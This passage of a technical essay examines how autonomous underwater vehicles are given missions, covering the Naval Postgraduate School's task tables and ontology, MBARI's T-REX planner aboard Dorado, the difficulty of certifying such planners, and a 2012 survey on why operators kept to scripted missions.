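| 5. Go to the recovery position | Mission complete | Abort | Abort |

The constraints are listed beside the table and apply either to the whole mission or to particular tasks. Throughout the mission, the vehicle must know its position to within a set accuracy, keep all its safety equipment working and be able to detect surface vessels within 5,000 metres. During the searches and the sampling, all its mission systems must also work. Until it heads for the recovery position, it must stay 1,000 metres to the side of any shipping lane or at least 20 metres deep. It must also keep 1,000 metres away from any vessel it detects.

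Suppose a fishing fleet is working over area A. The vehicle cannot search there and keep its distance from the boats, so the tactical level returns "constraint" and the vehicle heads for the rendezvous. If it had searched the area and found nothing, it would have gone to area B instead. An operator who reads the first row might well ask why boats over area A should cancel the search of area B. There may be a good reason or somebody may have made a mistake, but the operator can spot the question in a few seconds.

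Five tasks with three exits each give 15 transitions, and the operator has to read all of them. With two exits each, there would be 10. Counting each different sequence of replies as a separate run, the mission has 75 possible complete runs with three exits and 18 with two. A mission of 20 tasks with three exits each has 60 transitions but up to about 3.5 billion runs. Reading the transitions is still enough because the next task depends only on the current task and its reply, however the vehicle got there.

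The drawback is that the table has no memory, so the vehicle goes to the rendezvous in the same way whether or not it has the sample. If the sample should make a difference, the operator has to write the rendezvous twice, once for a vehicle that has the sample and once for a vehicle that doesn't, which makes the table longer.

### What exhaustive testing proves

People test the orders by playing the part of the vehicle. The engine prints "search area A", the tester types one of the three replies, and the engine prints the next order. The strategic level receives a single word whether the reply comes from a tester or the vehicle, so the test uses the same logic that will run at sea. An analyst can also check the table automatically for loops, unreachable tasks, and dead ends. A mission is certain to end if it has none of these and every task has a time limit.

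Going through all 15 transitions therefore proves which order follows each reply. Someone still has to check that these are the orders people wanted, and the group's 2013 paper contains an example of a mismatch. Brutzman and colleagues write that if the vehicle cannot search area A within its constraints, it should go to task 4, the rendezvous. In the test log printed with this rule, the tester refuses the search of area A, and the program orders a search of area B. Either the written rule or the program is wrong, and Brutzman and colleagues do not mention the discrepancy.

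The test treats every reply as true. Under the Naval Postgraduate School's scheme, Autosub Long Range would have returned "success" after its leg with the badly calibrated compass, and the table would have moved it to the next task. A constraint on navigational accuracy would have helped only if the vehicle could check its position against something independent of the compass, such as GPS at the surface.

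The table lists "abort" as an ending but doesn't specify what the vehicle then physically does. It may float up, settle on the seabed or head for a safe waypoint. That difference was what mattered for Autosub2 under the ice. A table also wouldn't have revealed the ice keel that blocked Autosub3 on mission 433, because the strategic level has no map.

### Checking the orders by machine

A tired reader can overlook a gap even in a short table, so the group added an automatic check, the mission execution ontology. An ontology is a formal vocabulary with rules about how its terms may relate, written in a language that reasoning software can process. The group wrote theirs in the Web Ontology Language, a web standard. The ontology's terms include mission, goal (its word for a task), constraint, vehicle and vehicle feature.

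Some rules govern the structure of the mission. It must start with exactly one goal, a constraint on the mission applies to every goal in it, and a goal can have at most one successor for each way of ending. Other rules determine whether a vehicle can perform the mission. The vehicle must be capable of every goal and have a feature that can test each constraint. For example, if an operator assigns the search-and-sample mission to a vehicle whose sensors cannot detect a surface vessel at 5,000 metres, the vehicle cannot test that constraint. Under the rules it therefore cannot perform the mission, and the operator should learn this before launch.

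Completeness is hard to check because the ontology language assumes that anything unstated may still be true. If an operator forgets to give a task a failure exit, the reasoning software treats the exit as unstated rather than missing. The rule allows at most one successor, so a task with none also satisfies it. The 2020 project also ran queries over its missions, and a query can list the tasks that lack an exit. In early 2017 the group still had trouble expressing rules that contain the word "every", including the rule that a vehicle can test every constraint, and it left the check for loops to separate software.

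No version of the ontology can supply a constraint the operator forgot. Orders that leave out the shipping lanes are as complete in form as orders that include them.

### Four naval scenarios

The 2020 report came from a joint project with Raytheon Missiles & Defense, which paid for it. Brutzman and colleagues worked through four scenarios that they chose as unclassified stand-ins for classified ones. The project's title refers to undersea systems, but the events in all four scenarios take place at the surface.

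In the sailor-overboard mission, an uncrewed aircraft or boat finds a sailor in the water and stays close until rescuers arrive. The ship is near enough for a person to take over the controls or order the vehicle away if it gets in the rescuers' way.

In lifeboat tracking, the vehicle does a similar job over the horizon, where contact may fail. Its operators therefore have to write its default behaviour in advance, including what it should do when fuel runs low.

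**Pirate attack.** The vehicle overtakes small boats that are trying to seize a merchant ship, warns them and, if they persist, attacks. A person must confirm the boats' identity and authorise lethal force.

An adversary makes a hospital ship emit a warship's electronic signals. In one version of the scenario, a robot swarm detects the threat and attacks at once, which is a war crime. In the other, a vehicle compares the signals with other information and needs a person's approval before it fires. Without that approval, it raises the alarm and searches for the real attacker.

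From these, the school's researchers derive four levels of qualification for a vehicle, much as a sailor qualifies for successive duties. The first covers lifesaving work near the ship, the second lifesaving at long range, the third long missions with the option of lethal force, and the fourth lethal force in the face of deception.

The hospital ship comparison shows that an identification step and an approval rule help, since one version has them and the other doesn't, but not that the notation would lead anyone to include them. "Detect threat, then attack" makes a very short table that any officer could read, and the ontology's rules about successors and vehicle features wouldn't reject it. The ontology could include a rule that every attack requires human permission, but somebody has to think of the deception, or at least of the need for the rule, before the table can help.

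The harder scenarios also break a condition that exhaustive testing depended on. The 2017 theory allows no loops in the strategic level, because a mission with a loop might never end and has no fixed number of runs. In the 2020 report, Brutzman and colleagues conclude that the pirate mission needs loops, with human checkpoints to keep it from getting stuck. A loop with a limit is still manageable. If a vehicle may repeat a warning at most ten times, an analyst can treat the loop as ten copies of the same task, with 30 transitions instead of 3. But the orders must include the limits, and the report leaves exactly how to express them in AVCL to future work.

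Testing was still limited. People had run the eight-phase sailor overboard mission interactively, with a Prolog or Lisp program issuing the orders, and the group had laid out all four missions in its simulator, the AUV Workbench, which models vehicle physics. The group listed automated testing of every choice, full demonstrations of every mission and field experiments as future work.

The sea trials of Phoenix and Aries are the evidence that the three-layer structure works in a real vehicle, but neither vehicle carried constraints of the new kind. Phoenix could not branch when a phase failed, and Aries had only two exits, success and failure. The trials therefore support the layers and the simple branching, while the evidence for the third exit and the ontology comes from interactive runs and simulation. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, an undated project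 page, describes simulation playback of the scenarios and mentions no sea trial.

### Circumstances that nobody foresaw

The operator's assurance covers "all foreseeable circumstances", but a vehicle that spends weeks out of contact will also encounter unforeseeable ones. The group has several replies to this objection.

In 2013 Brutzman and colleagues argued that the sea is a low-risk place to start because charts show most seabed structures, trawlers and diving operations are easy to locate, and few civilians move about under water. This is a fair account of the risk to bystanders, but it does not cover whether the vehicle survives or achieves its purpose, which is where the Autosub vehicles had problems.

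They also point out that the vehicle can refer hard cases to people. In their example, a vehicle is trailing an enemy submarine that escapes into a protected marine area. The vehicle either gives up and returns to base or flags the decision for a commander, much as a human captain would. Flagging requires contact, though, so a submerged vehicle far from a ship can only give up. In the 2020 report, a person can approve a critical step in advance and store the approval aboard. This removes the need for contact but again requires foresight, since a commander approving an attack, for instance, must base the decision on an imagined situation.

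The constraint exit handles more unforeseen events than the phrase "foreseeable circumstances" suggests. Nobody has to predict a fishing fleet over area A, because the 1,000-metre limit applies to any vessel. Similarly, a scripted rule about height above the seabed got Autosub3 over an uncharted ridge. The exit does not cover events that break no written limit, such as a compass error or a survey that is no longer useful.

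The group's last reply is that nobody should deploy a vehicle whose orders cannot deal with a loss of control. This position is coherent, and persuasive for an armed vehicle, but it rules out many missions where the worst likely result is losing the vehicle and some data. Autosub3's owner knowingly accepted about a one-in-five chance of losing it under Pine Island Glacier, and the scientists got their measurements.

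The comparison with a human crew weakens here. The group says its approach copies how navies already direct ships and submarines that are out of contact. The 2020 report quotes American joint doctrine on "mission command", in which a commander's orders state the purpose of an operation and leave the details to subordinates, who use their initiative when they cannot communicate. A table of tasks does roughly the reverse, giving the next step but not the reason for it. Suppose the commander in the five-task mission cares most about the sample, and one from area B would serve nearly as well. A crew that knew this and failed to get a sample in area A would try again in B. The vehicle instead goes straight to the recovery position, because the second row of the table specifies that move.

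An operator who had thought of it could add a sampling task in area B, which would also add three transitions to read. The group accepts that a robot does what people told it to do, which may differ from what they meant, and it makes whoever writes the orders responsible for making the two match.

### What the word "search" contains

The other main objection is that an officer may know success in task 1 leads to task 2 but still have little idea what the vehicle will do during task 1.

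The group gave one example of how the tactical level carries out a search. The vehicle must look for a target in Area A, which contains hazards, without a reliable map. The tactical level divides the area into cells, and the vehicle moves into a free neighbouring cell, looks for the target, and repeats. When it has nowhere new to go, it backs up one cell and marks the cell it just left as an obstacle to avoid re-entering it. The search ends when the vehicle finds the target or runs out of cells.

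This procedure contains loops and has to remember every cell it has marked. It will finish in any area of limited size, but nobody can test it on every possible terrain. A tester can at most confirm that each branch works as written. Exhaustive testing, the main attraction of the scheme, therefore does not extend to what happens inside a task.

The group answers that this is less serious than it looks, because a task always returns one of the three replies, whatever happens inside it. If the search procedure goes wrong, the task fails, and the table already lists what to do after a failure. If the procedure never finishes, a time limit on the tactical level ends it. For the same reason, the group accepts artificial intelligence inside a task, even experimental software, but rejects such software at the strategic level.

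That answer covers failures that the vehicle notices and searches that run too long, but not searches recorded as successes even though they missed a mine. If a search order requires a detection probability of 0.8 for each target, a search that exactly meets the standard still misses one mine in five on average. With three mines in the area, and independent chances of finding each, the vehicle finds them all only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The table records a success either way. The commander cares about whether the area is then safe for a ship, but no transition in the table includes that judgement.

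The approach therefore depends on people trusting the vehicle to do each task. That trust has to come from trials of the task itself, in waters like those of the mission, which is why the 2020 report sets out a qualification scheme. It also has to be renewed as tasks grow, because the group lets a thoroughly tested procedure become a single trusted task in a larger mission. Over the years, the same five boxes can come to hold much more behaviour, while the officer still reads 15 transitions and depends more and more on whoever tested the boxes.

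## T-REX on the Dorado vehicle: a planner aboard

The Naval Postgraduate School's group lets software plan within a task but not choose the next one. Engineers at the Monterey Bay Aquarium Research Institute (MBARI) let software do both. Their scientists wanted water samples from short-lived ocean features that nobody could chart before launch. The planner, T-REX, went to sea aboard Dorado, an AUV that had previously run scripted missions. The trials lasted about a year and ended with surveys for the scientists.

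### Behaviours with start times

A Dorado mission used to be a set of behaviours, such as diving to a depth, driving to a waypoint or getting a GPS fix. Before launch, the operator gave each one a start time, an end time and a maximum duration. Most missions ran the behaviours one after another, with a little flexibility in the timing of each.

The slack covers small errors. A descent that takes too long ends at its maximum duration, but the next behaviour then starts from the wrong depth, and the script doesn't compute how this affects the rest of the mission. The operator has to think through such effects before launch, and more uncertain missions have more of them. McGann, Py and colleagues (2008), in *Adaptive Control for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles*, call such scripts tedious to write and, worse, inflexible once the mission is under way.

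Intermediate nepheloid layers are hard to sample with a scripted plan. These sheets of water, cloudy with particles, start at the seabed and spread into the water above. Sea Technology (2012) describes them as episodic and as a possible means of transport for the larvae of seabed animals. An operator who scripts a water sample for 11:40 at a depth of 90 metres is guessing where the layer will be.

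### How T-REX builds a plan

T-REX stands for Teleo-Reactive Executive, where "teleo" means directed at a goal. An operator might ask it to survey a block of water, with limits on finishing time, depth and track spacing.

The simplest planner would run a single loop in which it senses, plans and acts. Planning a whole mission is slow, though, and by the time the software finished, the vehicle would have moved on and the plan would no longer match its situation. McGann and colleagues therefore divided the work among several control loops, called reactors, that look different distances ahead:

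| Reactor | How far it looks ahead | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Mission Manager | The whole mission, for example 10 hours | Chooses goals and their order |
| Navigator | About 60 seconds | Turns each leg into dives, waypoints and GPS fixes, and decides when to sample |
| Vehicle control | Not at all | Carries out commands and reports the results |

Goals pass down this hierarchy and observations pass up. A reactor receives a goal only when the goal is close enough in time to be useful. If the reactor may need *λ* seconds to deliberate and looks *π* seconds ahead, then at time *τ* it receives the goals that could start within the window

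*[τ + λ, τ + λ + π]*

With *λ* = 1 and *π* = 60, the Navigator would receive goals at second 1,000 that could start between seconds 1,001 and 1,061. Sending a goal later would leave the Navigator no time to work out the steps, while sending it earlier would commit the Mission Manager to a choice it might still need to change.

T-REX stores its plan as timelines. Each timeline holds the past and expected future of one quantity, such as the vehicle's position or the state of the water sampler, divided into time intervals. Each timeline belongs to one reactor. Other reactors can read it and request a future value, but only the owner can determine how to achieve that value.

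The engineers wrote a model that sets the rules for which stretches may go together. For example, the vehicle must be at the surface throughout a GPS fix, and any depth of 0.3 metres or less counts as the surface. The planner therefore adds a climb when a fix is requested. Another rule adds one to the count of used samples each time the sampler fires.

The times in the plan are ranges. T-REX might record that a dive starts at second 10 and lasts between 50 and 55 seconds, and that the drive to the waypoint starts when the dive ends. If the dive takes 53 seconds, the plan remains valid because that is within the range, and T-REX narrows the range to 53 and adjusts everything that depends on it. A script with a maximum duration also has some of this tolerance, but it doesn't work out how the actual duration affects later steps.

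Every second, T-REX updates its timelines from the vehicle's reports, passes down any goals that are due, and plans in the remaining time. It plans in small steps, each of which leaves the plan consistent, so a long calculation can run over many seconds while the timelines stay current.

When an observation contradicts the plan, T-REX keeps the observation and discards the expected value. For example, the Navigator's plan may call for the vehicle to be shallower than 0.3 metres, ready for a GPS fix, when the depth sensor reads one metre. If the rest of the plan cannot be adjusted to fit the observed value, the reactor discards the plan and builds a new one from the current state.

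That rule works as long as the sensor is right. A false seabed reading, like the one Autosub Long Range reported in 2022, would replace a correct expectation of deep water.

T-REX descends from NASA's Remote Agent, an experiment with a planner aboard a spacecraft. Remote Agent had three components, each with its own model, and its engineers had serious trouble integrating them. T-REX uses a single model at every level, so a reviewer has only one set of rules to read.

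### Deciding that the vehicle is inside a layer

No sensor reports directly that a vehicle is in a nepheloid layer. Water full of sediment scatters light, but so does a patch of plankton. Dorado's software took readings from two optical sensors and assigned each pair to a cluster, meaning a type of water with similar readings. A hidden Markov model then converted the sequence of clusters into a probability. Such a model assumes that something unobserved, here whether the vehicle is in or out of the layer, changes from step to step and influences what the sensors read. The probability of state *s* at time *t* is

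*pₜ(s) = a · p(c | s) · Σ p(s | s′) · pₜ₋₁(s′)*

where the sum runs over both possible earlier states *s′*. The term *p(c | s)* is the chance of seeing the latest cluster *c* in state *s*, and *p(s | s′)* is the chance that the vehicle has passed from *s′* to *s* since the last step. The factor *a* scales the two results so that they add up to 1. The engineers set the chances of passing from one state to the other by experience.

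Suppose, for illustration, that at each step the vehicle has a 95% chance of staying in its present state, inside or outside the layer, and that a murky cluster turns up 60% of the time inside and 10% of the time outside. If the probability of being inside starts at 5%, one murky reading raises it to 39% and a second straight after raises it to 80%. A single murky reading is therefore not enough to conclude that the vehicle is inside the layer, but a short run of them is.

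T-REX took a sample when the probability of being inside the layer outweighed the alternatives and other conditions were met, such as enough distance from the last sample. To do this, it set the sampler's timeline to "firing", and the planner worked out that this required choosing an unused canister and sending the command to fire it. Each canister holds two litres, fills in about two seconds and works once per mission. The model also estimated whether the vehicle had encountered the layer on its last track, and T-REX used this estimate to set the distance to the next track.

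### What the surveys found

T-REX issued 188 commands in four hours over the axis of Monterey Canyon, about one every 77 seconds. McGann and colleagues point out that with the old method, an operator would have had to specify all of them before launch and still could not have been sure of sampling as precisely as the scientists needed. The vehicle found the layer, adjusted the spacing of its tracks and took samples inside it. It did the same in another survey, of a plume flowing out of Elkhorn Slough, an inlet on the bay. The sampler did not fire outside the feature in either survey.

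The scientists also got useful material. Sea Technology reports larvae of polychaete worms and barnacles in samples from early 2008 and from that November.

Two surveys are a small test, however, and the optical data that triggered the sampler were also used to confirm that the samples came from the layer. McGann and colleagues report no false triggers, but they do not say how many patches of the layer the vehicle passed through without recognising them. They also did not run a script over the same water for comparison.

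Planning took less than 1% of the processor's time on average, on a modest 367 MHz computer, and 90% of the time the vehicle had nothing to plan. McGann and colleagues take this as a sign that their design is efficient. It is, but the planner also had little to do. The mission-level plan lasted from start to finish, and any replanning stayed within the Navigator's next minute or so. The surveys therefore tested whether T-REX could fill in a plan as it went along, but hardly tested whether it could replace one. No energy shortage forced it to choose which area to give up, and the first version of T-REX did not yet consider resources such as energy when it chose among goals.

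It is also unclear how much of the result depended on having a planner. Zhang, McEwen and colleagues (2010), at the same institute, sampled thin layers of plankton with a trigger that adapted to the water. It tracked the background level of chlorophyll fluorescence and the baseline under each peak, and checked that backscattered light was high at the same moment. The trigger did not need a planner to fire the vehicle's ten samplers at the peaks. Birch (2018) describes a much longer mission, in an eddy north of Maui, for which set behaviours were enough. A vehicle drifted under water for four days at about 100 metres, staying within the layer richest in chlorophyll and taking a sample every three hours, while another vehicle circled it and measured the surrounding water.

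A vehicle can thus sample inside a moving feature without a planner. A planner works out how each adaptation affects the rest of the mission. For example, a tighter set of tracks in one place uses up time that a later survey needs, and a trigger cannot weigh one against the other. This ability matters little when a mission has one feature and plenty of battery, as these missions did, but much more when several goals compete.

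The sampling rule also leaves out whether a thicker layer may lie ahead. It depends on whether the vehicle is in a layer and far enough from the last sample, so a vehicle with ten samplers could use them all on the thin edge of a layer that extends for kilometres. A scientist at the controls would probably save some for later.

### Hours beside a ship

MBARI's *AUVCTD program* (2025), a reprocessed set of Dorado's data, probably includes a record of the canyon trials. It lists a mission on 10 January 2008 with the comment "Autonomy group missions over canyon axis" and a note about the sampler firing "in nice layers". The mission reached a depth of 170 metres and lasted two and a quarter hours, too short to be the full four-hour survey, though it may belong to the same series. A later mission that MBARI labels "Autonomy TREX", on 17 September 2008, lasted about an hour and 40 minutes.

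The engineers worked close by, on the institute's support ship *Zephyr*. In one early trial they made T-REX bring the vehicle up after every 100 seconds under water and keep it at the surface for at least 40 seconds. At 1.5 metres per second, the speed of the later surveys, a vehicle covers only 150 metres in 100 seconds.

These interruptions did test the planner. The vehicle was heading for a fixed point, and each time a surfacing cut a leg short, the Navigator compared the vehicle's position with the target and added another leg to cover the remaining distance. In a longer mission, the vehicle reached one point with time left before the next surfacing, so it started towards the next one. A script could do the same if someone had thought to include a branch reading "if time remains, start the next leg", although the engineers thought no prewritten script could.

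Missions of a few hours beside a ship give little evidence of how the planner would perform alone for weeks. A fault in the model that shows up once in 100 hours would probably not appear in any of these missions, and if it did, someone could recover the vehicle the same day. Errors in position and energy use also have less time to build up, and the sea is unlikely to change enough in four hours to make the goals outdated.

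Evidence from longer missions is still thin. NOAA's *LRAUV Deployment Location* maps the track of Triton, a long-range AUV, along Monterey Canyon in July 2025. The fieldwork was for a project on artificial intelligence in deep-sea exploration, but the map's caption does not mention an onboard planner. HUGIN Endurance may have followed a fixed plan throughout its multi-week run, and the North Sea gliders replanned at the surface. None of these is a clear case of a planner choosing its own goals for weeks without human contact.

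### 1,957 possible plans

Certification means that a responsible body has accepted, on evidence, that a vehicle will behave within stated limits. For a scripted mission, much of that evidence is the script. If the vehicle has a planner, a reviewer can examine the goals, the model and the search procedure, but not the plan, because the planner has not produced it yet.

Suppose a mission has six optional goals that the planner may take in any order, dropping any it likes. The number of possible plans is the sum of *6! / (6 − k)!* for every number of goals *k* from 0 to 6:

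*1 + 6 + 30 + 120 + 360 + 720 + 720 = 1,957*

The leading 1 represents the plan that does nothing. Letting each goal take a short, normal or long time raises the total to 732,529 possible plans. With ten optional goals and no timing choices, there are nearly ten million.

A reviewer can check the naval school's mission orders one transition at a time, however many different runs they allow. T-REX gives the reviewer no such short list of transitions, because its next step can depend on the clock, the position, recent optical readings and any rule in the model that connects them. Even the plan for a given day is incomplete when the vehicle dives, since T-REX leaves details open until they are needed.

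Requiring one of the six goals and putting it first cuts the number of possible plans to 326. Fixing the first two goals cuts it to 65, few enough for a person to read in an afternoon. But each such requirement removes some of the freedom the planner was installed to provide.

The MBARI team ran T-REX extensively in simulation before and during the sea trials, which is a good way to find errors in the model. But testing provides weaker statistical evidence than one might hope. Even after 30 test missions without a broken limit, the true rate could still be nearly one broken limit in ten missions, at 95% confidence, and that estimate applies only to missions resembling the tests.

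When the planner runs on shore, the reviewer again has a plan to read. Two members of the T-REX team, Frédéric Py and Kanna Rajan, later worked on such a system at the University of Porto. *On Mixed-Initiative Planning and Control for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Chrpa, Pinto and colleagues, 2015) describes a trial of it with three small AUVs on a mock mine hunt in Porto's Leixões harbour. An operator marked areas and objects on a chart and chose the sensors. The software on shore then assigned the tasks to the vehicles and ordered them so that no vehicle would run out of energy and the whole job would finish as early as possible. If it found no workable plan, the operator had to relax a limit and try again.

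The result was a set of ordinary scripts that the operator could view and simulate before the vehicles ran them. Chrpa and colleagues wanted to spare an operator the work of planning for several vehicles at once. The arrangement also aids certification, though they do not present it that way. They also tried EUROPA2, the planning library underneath T-REX, and found that it scaled poorly to their intended problems.

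Scripts made by a planner have the same weaknesses as other scripts. On average, travel times differed from the plan by 40 to 60 seconds, and one vehicle's survey times differed by 108 seconds. These differences do no harm in a harbour where the operator can follow the vehicles over an acoustic link. On a mission of several weeks, they could add up and leave the vehicle short of time or energy, and software on shore cannot revise the plan until the vehicle makes contact.

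### Limits enforced outside the planner

A reviewer can also leave the planner aboard without checking it and certify a much smaller piece of software that sits between the planner and the controls. This software enforces a few fixed limits, such as a maximum depth, a keep-out zone or a latest time to turn for home. If it enforces them whatever command arrives, none of the 1,957 plans can take the vehicle past a limit, and the reviewer does not need to know which plan the vehicle will choose.

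T-REX's layout suits this approach, although McGann and colleagues chose it for fast reactions. T-REX sends every command to the vehicle control software, which runs on a separate processor. One of Dorado's old behaviours already held the vehicle within a band of depths.

An energy limit is harder to set than a depth limit because it must allow for the journey home. A vehicle 30 km from home, travelling at 1.5 metres per second, needs about five and a half hours to get back, so it must turn round while the battery still holds enough energy for that journey and a reserve. Against a current of 0.3 metres per second, the journey takes almost seven hours. The people who set the limit have to assume a worst-case current, and if they assume too strong a one, the vehicle will regularly turn back from surveys it could have finished.

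Engineers need to write each limit twice, once in the planner's model so that the planner avoids breaking it and once outside the model in case the model is wrong. If the model omits a keep-out zone, the planner may try to send the vehicle across it, have the command blocked, discard the plan and produce the same command again. The vehicle stays safe but makes no progress.

Like any trigger, an outside limit also relies on its sensors, and its preset action, such as surfacing, has to be safe where the vehicle is.

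Such limits also cover only what people want the vehicle to avoid. A planner can stay within all of them and still skip the one area the scientists cared about, or use all its samplers on the first thin layer it meets.

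## Why operators kept to scripts: a survey of 25 specialists

Nearly five years after T-REX first sampled over Monterey Canyon, most oceanographic AUVs still followed scripts. In *Adaptive autonomous underwater vehicles*, Brito, Lewis and colleagues asked 25 specialists why, collecting the answers online starting in October 2012. Two of the researchers, Brito and Griffiths, had helped estimate Autosub3's chance of loss using a similar method.

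The researchers asked why operators had not adopted adaptive mission planning. The researchers defined this as an onboard system that shapes the mission plan during the dive so that the vehicle finds and samples features better. This broad definition covers both a full planner such as T-REX and a single trigger that starts an extra survey.

### A tree of causes

The 25 specialists had 237 years of experience between them, an average of about nine and a half each. Twelve worked for research laboratories, eight for companies and five for government institutions.

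Each specialist divided 100% confidence among five possible causes: uncertainty about how the vehicle would respond, poor understanding of the technology, cost, small benefits and unclear law. Three of these branched into more specific causes. Uncertainty about the vehicle's response, for example, could come from too few demonstration trials or from a lack of risk assessment. The confidence in a root cause is the product of the percentages along its branch. If a specialist gave 40% to uncertainty about the vehicle's response and attributed three-quarters of that to too few trials, the confidence in that root cause was 30%.

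Uncertainty about the vehicle's response was the leading concern, averaging 37% with a median of 40%, and 14 of the 25 specialists ranked it highest. *Online plan modification in uncertain resource-constrained environments* (Harris, Hawes and Dearden, 2021) gives 39.7%, but it cites an earlier round of the study, *The Role of adaptive mission planning and control* (Brito, Bose and colleagues, 2012), which drew on only nine specialists.

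Among the root causes, too few demonstration trials led with 23.7%, followed by small benefits with 18.1% and complexity with 12.4%. The table gives all ten, rounded to whole percentages, with the averages for four professional groups:

| Root cause | All 25 | Engineers | Managers | Technologists | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain response: too few demonstration trials | 24 | 42 | 24 | 21 | 20 |
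| Uncertain response: no risk documentation | 7 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Uncertain response: no probabilities for the risks | 6 | 3 | 11 | 3 | 7 |
| Not understood: too complex | 12 | 12 | 7 | 11 | 29 |
| Not understood: badly explained | 6 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Not understood: too little publicity | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Benefits too small | 18 | 16 | 16 | 27 | 5 |
| Too expensive: no set development cycle | 8 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
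| Too expensive: development costs unclear | 8 | 2 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Legal uncertainty | 6 | 4 | 11 | 5 | 3 |

How the tree divides the causes affects their ranking. Poor understanding of the technology accounts for 23% in total, more than small benefits, but the tree splits it into three root causes and counts small benefits as one, so small benefits rank second among the root causes.

The first place for demonstration trials is also less solid than it looks. Specialists who thought operators were unsure of the vehicle's behaviour could blame only missing trials or missing risk assessment. The tree had no option for the view that the behaviour is hard to predict however many trials are run. One manager said almost that, writing that the problem was sometimes an actual failure to predict the vehicle's response and not just a perceived one. A long run of trials would reassure someone who merely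 lacks evidence, but it would do less for someone who doubts that a planner's next decision will resemble its earlier ones.

The figures also reflect what the specialists believed about other people's reasons, and nobody checked them against the decisions operators had made. The researchers tried to pick people with no stake in the findings, but at least four of the 25 developed adaptive control or planning software and were in effect explaining why others had not adopted work like theirs. The 6% for legal uncertainty is probably the least reliable number in the table, because the panel had no lawyers. The researchers acknowledge this and note that a vehicle on a long mission may cross into another country's waters, and that the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has no specific provision for autonomous systems.

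### What the professions disagreed about

Engineers, managers and technologists named the same top two root causes, too few trials and small benefits, though technologists put small benefits first. Researchers put complexity first and gave small benefits only 5%. The survey paper leans toward reading this as a gap between people who build planners and people who have to run them, and it stresses that the differences are statistically significant.

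The groups are too small to support many of these comparisons. Each has four or five members, and eight of the 25 specialists belong to none. The technologists' average of 27% for small benefits comes mainly from one person, who gave that cause 80%, while the other three averaged about 9%. One researcher gave 100% to poor understanding of the technology, and the other four split their confidence almost evenly between that and uncertainty about the vehicle.

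The survey probably also contains a labelling mistake. It uses "expert 7" for both the geology professor who gave 100% to poor understanding and a manager quoted as calling the algorithms "reasonably well understood".

The significance test is inconclusive. It is meant for counts of separate answers but was applied to averaged percentages, and its result depends on which group serves as the baseline. When the test compares managers and researchers on root causes, the p-value is 0.233 (not significant) with one group as the baseline and below 0.005 with the other.

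### Two projects that had the software and hardly used it

The researchers also questioned three scientists outside the panel who had used adaptive planning or intended to. Two described projects in which the software was ready but the vehicle still ran scripts.

In the first, a study of squid, Moline and Benoit-Bird (2016) fitted a REMUS 600, a commercial AUV, with echosounders at two frequencies (*Sensor Fusion and Autonomy as a Powerful Combination for Biological Assessment*). Squid reflect the two frequencies differently from other animals, so software aboard could pick out individual squid and estimate their length. The software sent a "1" to a second control computer if the vehicle detected 100 squid longer than 20 cm within a minute, across a depth range of 600 metres, and a "0" if it did not. Each signal took less than 30 seconds to produce. After a series of ones, the second computer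 took over, paused the main mission and started a secondary one. According to Offshore Energy's *Scientists Pre-Programme AUVs to Make Independent Decisions*, the secondary mission was to report the vehicle's position and run a preprogrammed grid that mapped the squid in finer detail.

Compared with T-REX, this is hardly planning. People had written both missions before launch, so an operator could have read every step, and the vehicle decided only when to switch. Even so, the adaptive part was fully operational on only one of 50 dives.

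The scientist from that project blamed funding, saying that agencies want the vehicles to collect as much data as possible and do not necessarily want to pay for autonomy. The same scientist would have changed "benefits are not significant" in the tree to "not understood", because many people do not see what smarter sampling would add. If other specialists felt the same, some of the 18% attributed to small benefits should be counted under poor understanding.

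Sirius, an Australian AUV that photographs the seabed, was the other case. In 2010 its team had software that could choose where to survey next to classify habitats better, but they tested it only offline and never used it to steer the vehicle. The project's scientist gave three reasons. The marine scientists who sponsored the work were happy with a regular grid and cared about accurate positions, reliability and good pictures. The vehicle's time in the water was a small part of a field trip that also included preparation, steaming to the site, launch and recovery, so a shorter dive saved little time. And a team that got on a ship was usually there to collect somebody's dataset, which an experimental algorithm might have put at risk.

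Distrust was a lesser reason on Sirius. The software solved a problem that its sponsors did not have.

### Mapping dives, ship time and long missions

The technologist who gave 80% to small benefits made a similar argument. He or she wrote that at least three-quarters of dives are standard mapping patterns, where the user wants systematic coverage of a given area. That figure describes one group's work, not the whole field, but the point holds wherever the product is a complete map, because a planner has nothing to choose between if every square metre matters equally.

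Another specialist, who led the development of adaptive software, argued that ship time is costly and that scientists write their proposals around technology that already works. If a scripted dive will produce the map, they have little reason to risk losing it.

Some arithmetic shows how strong this argument is for short dives. If a scripted map is worth 100 and an adaptive survey 110, adaptation is worthwhile only if its chance of spoiling the dive is below about 9%. Thirty trials without a fault cannot rule out a rate that high. But if adaptation would double the useful data, as it might on a mission tracking a moving plume, it breaks even at a 50% chance of a spoiled dive. This calculation leaves out the possible loss of the vehicle, which is worth far more than one map. The technologist suggested placing the planner inside "hard" safety rules, which engineers can do by enforcing limits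 outside the planner. The vehicle would then be safe, but the people who want the data would still need protection against a spoiled dive.

Long missions therefore have the most to gain. The specialist who wrote about ship time thought that long programmes run from land had more incentive to try autonomy and took less risk in doing so. A manager agreed that the benefits could be significant on long missions, but added that operators are reluctant to give an expensive vehicle full freedom when they cannot keep continuous track of it. Operators need a planner most when the vehicle is away for a month and they see almost nothing of what it does, and least when they can watch it closely from a ship.

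The lack of trials is also hard to fix because people running short dives have little reason to test adaptive planning, and people running long ones want evidence first. The survey's researchers propose that groups with working software run missions for groups without it, with the second group setting the goals and the test of success. They point out that the field had not agreed whether a successful trial meant finding the feature, finding it quickly, or finding it in few attempts. They would start in open and coastal water, where mistakes have less serious consequences.

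One senior engineer, who gave 70% to small benefits, thought that adaptation might belong on shore. An AUV's sensors have a short range, which limits how much it can usefully adapt, and a computer on land can combine reports from many vehicles. The survey's researchers treat this answer as possibly biased because it assumes that the vehicle would need an onboard model of the surrounding ocean. Some tasks don't require one, and T-REX sampled its cloudy layers without one. But a vehicle needs information from beyond its own track to decide which of several distant areas to spend the next week in, and the engineer's argument is a good one for such decisions. Revising plans on shore does require contact with the vehicle, though.

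### Since 2012

Harris and colleagues, writing almost a decade after the survey opened, still found that many operators preferred simple scripted patterns, such as the back-and-forth "lawnmower" survey. They note that operators hold back a large share of the battery in case the vehicle uses more than expected, so on an average mission it does less than it could. They propose plan modification as a remedy.

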